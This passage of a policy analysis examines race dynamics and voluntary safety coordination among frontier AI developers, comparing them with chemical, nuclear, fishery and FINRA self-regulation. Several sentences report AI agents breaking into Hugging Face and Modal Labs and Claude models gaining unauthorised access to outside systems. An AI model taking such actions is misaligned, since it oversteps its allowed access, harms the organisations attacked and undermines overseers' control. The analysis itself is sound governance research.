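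When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Each extra win is worth the team's safety level times *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is larger than *en*. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

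The next table comes from putting µ = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for three levels of information.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

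These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts; the comparisons between them are more useful. Halving the enmity reduces the risk in every column, sometimes by a lot, and Felstead uses this result to argue that joint safety work could make the race less dangerous by making it less hostile. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.

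When teams know each other's capabilities, a leader who is well ahead can be careful, but one with a rival close behind cuts its safety level to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish test scores with most releases, so their situation is probably closer to the right-hand column than the left.

Better detection helps in the racing game because it shows a developer whether its rival has kept a promise, whereas the risk in the other model rises when a developer knows how capable its rival is. An outside inspector could confirm that a company had completed its safety tests without disclosing how powerful the new model was. In practice the two kinds of information may be hard to separate, since tests for dangerous abilities also measure ability.

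The model has one race with one winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. That would be more favorable to cooperation, because companies that cheat would have to face the consequences.

### When trust is enough

All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote that paper, and they wanted to know what would make companies more willing to develop AI responsibly if they expected others to do the same. They identify five conditions that help:

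- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Cooperating together brings large gains.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that cheats on a cautious rival doesn't gain much.
- Everyone does badly if everyone cheats.

A company should cooperate if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from cheating, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. In the racing game above, no amount of trust is enough to make A cooperate, because A would still race and collect 5 even if it were certain that B would hold back.

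If customers or the law punish careless releases, racing past a cautious rival might bring only 2 instead of 5. A will then hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If the payoff when both race also falls from 1 to 0, because the companies would share the blame for an accident, A will hold back if it sees any chance that B will. In these versions, trust can lead the companies to cooperate, so anything that builds trust helps.

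A meeting called by a regulator can build trust, but it does little to change the payoffs. It is enough only for companies that would choose to hold back if they were assured that others would too.

Askell and colleagues think that the payoffs have already changed in other industries. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. Close competition between leading developers adds to the pressure to cut corners on safety, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

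The paper's analysis is limited to a pessimistic case in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and in some industries latecomers do better. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which the paper describes as implausible, and it warns that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The paper adds that its one-shot game is too gloomy if companies interact repeatedly, unless AI advances so fast that there is effectively only one round. Real cooperation is also a matter of degree. Two companies may honestly disagree about whether one of them has kept an agreement to be responsible, and each may then retaliate against a breach that the other doesn't think it committed.

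### The background threat

One way to change the payoffs is to make developers expect a law if they fail to agree. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this approach for pollution. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary deal, and a legislature may impose a mandate if the deal falls through. In SRCC's teaching slides, *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, the firm accepts if the cost of the deal is no more than the mandate's cost multiplied by the probability of a mandate.

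Suppose a deal would cost a developer 40 and a law would cost it 100. The developer should accept the deal if it thinks the chance of the law is at least 0.4. At 0.3, it would accept a deal costing up to 30. If the law is so far off that the developer counts its cost as only 50 today, the chance must be at least 0.8 to justify the deal costing 40. Legislation three years away is a weak threat to a company that expects to have won or lost by then.

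A weak threat of legislation also makes the regulator less demanding. If a mandate would bring the public a net benefit of 200 and has a 0.4 chance of passing, a regulator that cares about expected benefits should accept any deal worth at least 80. At a chance of 0.1, it should accept 20. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm there is always some deal that both sides prefer to waiting, but how much the firm has to do depends on how likely legislation is. A signed voluntary agreement is therefore weak evidence that it requires much of the firm.

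Companies can also act early to prevent a law, or to shape one so that it hurts their competitors. A developer that expects a mandate to burden its rivals more than itself may not mind the threat of one.

A further problem arises when the threat applies to a whole industry, because each firm would like the others to do enough to avert it. Letting others bear the cost of a shared benefit is called free riding. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates it with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax if the firms don't reach that level voluntarily. If both join the voluntary scheme, each cuts emissions to 8 and earns 96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 and earns 84, while the free rider still earns 100. If neither joins, the tax leaves each with 64.

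Each firm does better by joining only if the other stays out, so exactly one joins. The scheme still meets its target, but at a higher total cost than if both firms had shared the work, because each further unit of emissions a firm cuts costs more than the last. A tougher target can stop the scheme altogether. If the regulator wants emissions of 12, a firm that acts alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax, and nobody joining becomes a stable outcome. In a larger industry, either nobody joins or the number of firms that join is the smallest for which joining is still worthwhile.

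This result is fairly encouraging for pollution, because one factory's extra cuts make up for another's excess. It would be less encouraging for AI, because one developer cannot offset another's dangerous release by being twice as careful with its own models. A scheme that leaves out even one leading company may therefore achieve little.

A regulator could respond by promising to impose the mandate if any leading developer breaks the deal. With the same numbers, a firm that left would then get 64 instead of 100, and joining would be its best choice as long as it expected the other to join. But staying out would be its best choice if it expected the other to stay out, so each firm would still need some assurance that the other would join. The arrangement would also let one holdout trigger the mandate for everyone, including companies that had kept to the deal.

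### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tested self-regulation on a large scale. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

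The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify how much to cut emissions. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. When Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the association, it had expelled no one for failing to meet the requirements.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990. The paper weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Without those adjustments, a large company making dangerous chemicals would look worse than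 a small one making harmless chemicals, even if the large company ran its plants better.

Members of Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards, as we would expect if some companies had joined for the reputation and then made less effort. When King and Lenox compared firms with themselves over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. Their models also explained little of the variation between firms, and members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at roughly the same rate as before.

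The programme appears to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The programme may have worked better on accidents than on emissions because an accident destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. If so, AI developers might cooperate well on preventing embarrassing failures of their own products but badly on slowing down.

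King and Lenox suspect that the chemical industry was mainly protecting a shared reputation. Polluted water hurt the companies only if people noticed and blamed them, so a trade association could help its members by improving public opinion without making the water cleaner. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did less harm to other companies after the industry formed Responsible Care. Responsible Care succeeded by that measure, but the measure doesn't show whether people living near the plants were safer.

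The association later tightened the programme. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, it added outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short, and there were some signs of improvement. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, using data from 821 plants, detected no average effect on emissions from the outside certification requirement, which took effect in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found that the requirement had no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

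These later results cast doubt on the idea that inspection alone will make AI pledges work. The racing game suggests one reason: if a company loses almost nothing when it is caught, raising the chance of detection barely changes its expected loss. Certifiers may also have checked paperwork more carefully than they checked plants.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, is the usual counterexample. The main account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the plant operators, who each had a strong interest in how well the others ran their reactors because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

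INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect plants and rates what they find. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so they can see which of their peers is at the bottom. Rees considered the embarrassment of a low rating a powerful incentive. There is also a financial incentive, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

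The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up the peers and the insurer. When King and Lenox wrote, INPO had passed its findings to the Commission only twice in about two decades, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. But every operator knew that INPO could make another referral. Askell and colleagues also suggest that this link to a regulator may be why INPO did better than Responsible Care.

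The evidence for INPO is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement that Rees attributes to peer pressure may have come from ordinary regulation.

Nuclear operators also faced less competition than AI developers do. There were few companies, and regulation limited how much they competed. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs would not usually lose its customers to another utility, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. It is also easier for a company to share safety lessons when its rivals can't use them to take its business.

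Insurance would be harder to copy too. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, with the government backing them for larger losses, and that insurance had not prevented Three Mile Island. Insurers can set sensible premiums for familiar kinds of accidents, but they have little evidence for pricing kinds that have never happened. They might still be useful for smaller AI failures, which are common enough to price.

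### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that groups can sometimes coordinate without an outsider who has the power to punish, although both cases suggest they need one. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations, often under rules they made and enforced themselves. Many economists had assumed that only private ownership or the state could stop people from exhausting a shared resource.

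At Alanya in Turkey, for example, about 100 fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. They drew up a list of sites, drew lots for them each September, and moved along one site a day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisher who found someone else in his place objected at once, so policing the scheme took almost no extra effort. Even here the state had a small role, since the fishers left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police.

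Ostrom looked for features that the lasting arrangements shared and the failures lacked. Four of these features are easy to compare with the position of AI developers.

**Clear membership.** Users have to know who may take from the resource and who may not. Frontier AI does well on this for now. Thomas thinks a compulsory body for frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen members, few enough to meet around one table. But one important company has stayed out of the industry's main forum, developers in China have little reason to feel bound by an American agreement, and newcomers can catch up. Newcomers were part of the trouble at Bodrum, one of the failed Turkish fisheries Ostrom described, where trawlers and charter boats joined the existing small fishing boats.

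**Monitoring.** Voluntary coordination is more likely to hold when the users of a shared resource, or people who answer to them, watch what everyone does. A fishing net in the wrong place is easy to see, but a developer can shorten its safety tests without any competitor noticing. Large data centres are hard to hide, but seeing one reveals little about how carefully it is being used. Employees know much more, and they move between companies and sometimes speak out. Still, developers fall furthest short on this condition, and they could improve by letting in inspectors.

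**Graduated sanctions.** In Ostrom's cases, a first offence usually brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones. A mild fine reminds the offender of the rules and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. Developers have few small penalties to use. They can criticise a rival in public or expel it from a forum, but an expelled company is no longer bound by the rules it was breaking. King and Lenox observe that competition law often limits the penalties that rivals in a trade association may impose on each other.

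**Cheap dispute resolution.** Farmers who share irrigation canals around Valencia in Spain take complaints to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral and usually decides on the spot. AI developers have no similar body for disputes over safety promises. This is probably the easiest of the four conditions to meet, because developers could appoint a small technical panel. The panel would need access to confidential test results, though, so it could do little without better monitoring.

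Another of Ostrom's conditions is that governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. For AI developers, that depends mainly on antitrust law.

The people of a fishing village suffer if they ruin the fishery, and many expect their children to fish there, so they gain little by overfishing for one season. A developer, however, may hope that one good year will put it permanently ahead. Even a group that met all of Ostrom's conditions might serve its own members well and neglect outsiders its mistakes could hurt. Her work is a good reason not to dismiss voluntary coordination, but it supports leaving developers entirely to themselves less than their small number might suggest.

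### Signs to watch for

A regulator can see much of what developers sign and do, but not how they perceive their payoffs. The theory and the older cases suggest where to look.

| What to look at | Coordination is likely to hold if | Coordination is likely to fail if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the promise | It names an act, a deadline and a test that an outsider could apply | Each company sets its own target and marks its own work |
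| Cost so far | Members have already delayed a release or given up a sale | Members have promised only what they planned to do anyway |
| Distance between the leaders | The leader can afford a delay | Two or more are level, and one is about to release a model |
| Companies outside | They are few and well behind | One of them is close to the front and gaining customers |
| Discovery of breaches | Inspectors or staff report them within weeks | They come out through leaks or accidents, months later |
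| Response to a breach | Other members impose some cost, even a small one | Other members say nothing, or do the same |
| Background threat | An agency already holds the power, or a bill has the votes | Signatories are successfully lobbying against the law that would replace their promise |

The number of companies that sign a voluntary agreement is a poor guide to whether it will hold. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, grew from 130 to 160 member firms between 1990 and 1996, but its members didn't improve faster than the rest of the industry. The companies with the most to hide may be the most eager to join. Friendly relations between chief executives are only slightly better evidence, since they may end once someone has to give something up.

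Some of these signs are visible on the day of signing, when an official can read the promise, see who is missing and ask what power the government would use if the promise failed. If the text has no deadline and no outsider can check the promise, the official can ask for something stronger without waiting for a breach. Other signs appear only when keeping the promise would put a developer at a disadvantage, usually because a rival is about to release a better model. A regulator would therefore learn more by reviewing an agreement just after the next major release than on its first anniversary.

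## What frontier developers have agreed among themselves

Some of the voluntary agreements that frontier developers have made since 2023 have already lasted through many model releases. The first large one came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to have testers try to break their models before release, to share information about risks, to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and to protect the weights of unreleased models, the files that hold what a model has learned. The other four commitments included labelling AI-generated content.

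The companies intended the commitments to last until laws covered much the same issues. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so they did not cover a new model slightly less powerful than the leading ones. The White House appointed no inspector, set no penalty, and gave the companies no procedure for complaining about one another.

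*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) later scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since it may protect its weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders could not tell the careful companies from the careless ones, so a developer willing to hold back only if its rivals did the same learned very little from the commitments.

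### The Frontier Model Forum

Within a week of the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and new capabilities that worried them.

Warnings about attackers are probably the easiest thing for competitors to share. A company loses little by telling the others about a new way past a model's safeguards, because the same attackers are likely to try every model, and it will want similar warnings in return. It is harder for a company to tell rivals that its own unreleased model has done something dangerous, because that reveals how capable the model is and may end up in the news.

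A developer can also share such information publicly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No agreement required either company to take these steps. Because OpenAI's disclosure was public, developers outside the Forum could learn from it too.

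Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the most important American company outside the Forum. Thomas notes that every other major frontier lab belongs, but that the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Joining also commits a company to rather little. Meta is a member, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

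If one member accused another of releasing a model too early, the Forum would have no power to decide who was right. It is a fairly useful channel for information, but disputes between developers are mostly about things they don't want to tell each other.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and got more wrong.

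The findings were mixed for both companies, which makes them more believable than if they had clearly favored the tester. A rival is also a skilled examiner because it has built similar systems and knows where they tend to fail. But it has an interest in the result, and each company chose its own tests. The models were already on the market, so the exercise could lead to improvements but could not delay a release.

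The joint testing did not settle other disputes between OpenAI and Anthropic. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. OpenAI said the cutoff was unrelated to the joint testing. The episode shows that two developers can cooperate on safety during a dispute over access, but that the tester's access depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing. Neither company had a duty to repeat the tests or to fix the problems the other found.

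### When a rival's release loosens the rules

Most leading developers have also published safety policies that set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. Some have reserved the right to relax those safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

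Other companies also made their safety commitments depend partly on competitors, but in different ways. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a similar model already on the market could lower the assessed risk even without a clause about competitors. Anthropic's earlier policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without similar safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its broader guarantee about new releases, and it now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

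A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already use one unguarded model to plan an attack, a second may help them only slightly, so a careful company would lose customers for almost no gain in safety. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because every carelessly trained model adds another chance of an accident even if nobody misuses it. If each of five developers independently runs a 2% risk of a serious accident, the chance of at least one is about 9.6%, yet each company could truthfully say that it added only about 2 percentage points.

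The clauses can also lead other developers to weaken their safeguards when one developer is careless. Suppose five developers keep their safeguards at 8 on a ten-point scale, and a sixth, which has promised nothing, releases a comparable model at 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the five could consider dropping to 4 and still be more careful than the sixth. None would have broken its own policy, yet the public would face six weakly guarded models instead of one. If the sixth then dropped to 2, the others could follow again. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

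A rival-release clause resembles the repeated racing game in which both developers hold back until one of them races. In that game, the prospect of retaliation discourages the first breach. But the clause is a poor deterrent, because a reckless developer loses only some of its advantage when others relax their safeguards too, and the public bears most of the added danger. A company can also rarely see all the safeguards on a rival's model, so it may relax its own in response to a breach that never happened.

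These clauses matter more now that some laws rely on company policies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that uses an exception in its own framework is still following that framework. Without writing the safeguards themselves, regulators could ask that a developer be bound to keep a minimum level of safeguards whatever its rivals do, and to restore its original safeguards once the rival has improved.

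### Calls to slow down

Sharing information and testing models do not change the pace of development. The lab employees who asked the US government for help addressed that pace in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July 2026. They wanted an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). According to Nolan, they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. They signed as individuals, so the statement did not bind their employers.

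The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, had by then made the subject more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. A developer can evidently pause alone for a time after an alarming incident, but it is harder to pause before one happens, or for long enough to fall behind competitors.

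Dario Amodei's September essay was more specific about checking. The evaluators Anthropic promised to admit would verify that it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. He wanted governments to require the same of other developers. But because laws take time, he also thought companies should set standards together in the meantime, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

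His rivals' replies were friendly, but they did not all agree to the same thing:

- Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Both he and Altman appear in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
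- Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was right but the details needed working through, and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body.

Musk's version would not address much of what worries Amodei. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased model, so holding back releases would not have stopped them. Holding back releases would also do little about Amodei's other main concern, companies using their newest models internally to build the next ones.

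In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House agreement reached that autumn had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Working with embedded evaluators is the strongest of the voluntary promises because outsiders can confirm that it is happening. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They suggest asking every developer to name the person who can say no, give the date when the arrangement began, provide a number that someone else can measure, and identify a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. A developer could publish all of this now without its rivals' agreement. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop a release, and a law could make the arrangement permanent.

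The next promise, to go slower, will be much more expensive to keep. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with obligations of that size has a strong reason to earn revenue from its next model quickly, even if its chief executive sincerely wants to slow down.

Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and the French developer Mistral, joined six countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

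The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched on 4 December 2026, are weaker still. Executives from the main American developers attended the launch, and their companies had helped draft the ten principles. No company formally signed them, and they include no reporting duty or means of enforcement, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Two companies arguing over who caused an accident could both cite the principle that developers and the companies using their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

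### The planned standards authority

The most ambitious scheme is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a proposed industry body that would turn the developers' promises into common standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks needed no antitrust waiver and had been going on for several weeks, which means they began before Amodei's essay.

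SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, described a plan that the companies hoped to carry out by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Later reports disagree about how far the companies had got. ETV Bharat reported that they had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. The more detailed *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese journalist 李, describes him as one of several people under discussion, some of whom nobody had formally contacted.

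The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. According to 李, officials then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. So the lack of public supervision was partly the government's choice. Officials tried the least intrusive measure first, apparently without saying when they would review the result or what they would do if it failed.

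SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what the developers' earlier promises require in practice. This might be its most useful job, since many disputes about promises are over wording. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

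Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not explained what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. They also had not settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to be part of the first round of evaluations, but their models could come under the standards later if they reached a capability threshold that SAFA would set.

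One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation. SAFA would do more than respond to public worry if it could examine a member's confidential test results and publish a finding against that member. It could then at least settle disputes over whether a developer had kept its word.

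### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, and it supervises American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. The details about FINRA in the table come from Thomas.

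| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for every brokerage firm | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | By the SEC, with public comment | No public body involved | No public body involved |
| Checks on members | FINRA examines them and investigates suspected breaches | No legal power to inspect | Certified auditors, and perhaps SAFA itself |
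| Penalties | Fines, repayment to victims, suspension, permanent bans | No legal penalties | Not announced |
| Appeals | To FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | None | Not announced |

The first row matters most. A stockbroker that FINRA expels can no longer trade securities, so FINRA can back even a small fine with the threat of expulsion. A developer that SAFA expelled would lose its certificate but could go on releasing models. Losing the certificate might still hurt if insurers, large customers or government buyers required it. But then a private body would have real power over the market without any of the public controls that apply to FINRA.

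FINRA can change its rules faster than a legislature probably could, which suits AI particularly well. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes usually take a few months. Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar system for AI, with a new agency to approve the rules and compulsory membership for companies above set levels of computing power, revenue or research spending. The industry body could suspend a model whose developer had skipped required tests. If the body failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

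The comparison is weaker on membership size. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and it can discipline one of them without much affecting the rest. An AI body might have a dozen, and under Thomas's plan each would have a seat on the board, so close competitors would constantly be judging one another. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, and proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. He also argues that an agency could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands.

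The stockbrokers' own regulator also got into trouble, despite public supervision. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading costs high for investors. The body that later became FINRA was supposed to be policing them. The SEC responded by requiring that body to put more outsiders on its board, including in seats reserved for the public. Rivals in a self-regulatory body had been able to serve themselves at their customers' expense for years. Once the facts came out, though, the SEC had the power to change the body, and nobody would have that power over SAFA.

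### Who would write the rules

That is close to what Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, fears about AI. He accepts the need for guardrails but asks who will write them, which companies will have a say, and "whose interests the rules are protecting", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere had already signed the White House commitments, and it joined the Paris call alongside two of the companies he accuses. This record fits his claim that he objects to who is in charge, not to safety rules.

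Others besides Andrew Ferguson of the FTC have raised similar worries. Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for makers of open models, who might have little part in writing the standards. Bill Gates made a different complaint, that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Gomez worries that the rules will be too hard on outsiders and Gates that they will be too soft on members, and a badly designed body could have both problems.

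Membership open to any company would help, as the developers and their supporters can argue, but it would help less if newcomers joined after three companies had defined a frontier model and written the tests. Cohere would need a vote while the standards were still in draft. It might also fail to qualify, if SAFA admitted only developers above a threshold its founders had chosen.

Independent evaluators are another possible safeguard. They would stop the largest developers from assessing their own work, but would apply standards that those developers had written. SAFA would also certify the auditors, and Gomez's example of the credit rating agencies applies best to that role. SAFA could avoid repeating the SEC's mistake by publishing its criteria and letting a rejected auditor appeal to someone outside the industry. It would also have to avoid conflicts of interest in its own appointments.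 Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers, and she could not fairly help decide which of METR's competitors to certify.

Thomas thinks the danger is smaller in AI than in finance, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, and anyone who could afford to build one could also afford to comply with safety rules. This is convincing for companies at the frontier, but less so for a company like Cohere if corporate customers start to demand the same certificate for less powerful models. A rule that explicitly exempted weaker models would solve much of this problem, if customers paid attention to the exemption.

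Public supervision is the most complete reply, because an agency that must approve the rules can reject those that mainly hurt competitors, and public comment gives smaller companies a chance to object first. California is trying a version with no industry body in charge. It has passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and another law that creates a state register of AI auditors. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

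This lowers the risk that the largest developers will write the rules for themselves, but it has a drawback. When SB 813 was still a bill, Thomas objected that it gave developers no direct part in setting standards, which would exclude the people who knew most about the newest models. He also objected that participation was voluntary, so the pressure to race would remain. Hassabis says a testing body needs expensive computing power and highly paid staff, and he expects most of the funding to come from industry. FINRA is also funded by its members' fees, about $1.3 billion a year. Industry money is therefore probably unavoidable, and the more useful safeguard is to fix the fees by law, so that a developer cannot withhold them after a finding it dislikes.

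## How competition law limits agreements between developers

American antitrust law may forbid developers from agreeing on a common safety standard or a joint slowdown, because both are agreements between competitors. The law stays in force when the government leaves developers to settle disputes themselves, so choosing not to step in still affects what they can agree to. Developers can share warnings about hackers with little legal risk. But if they agree to delay their next models, a court could find that they broke the law, even if the delay made everyone safer.

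### What the Sherman Act forbids

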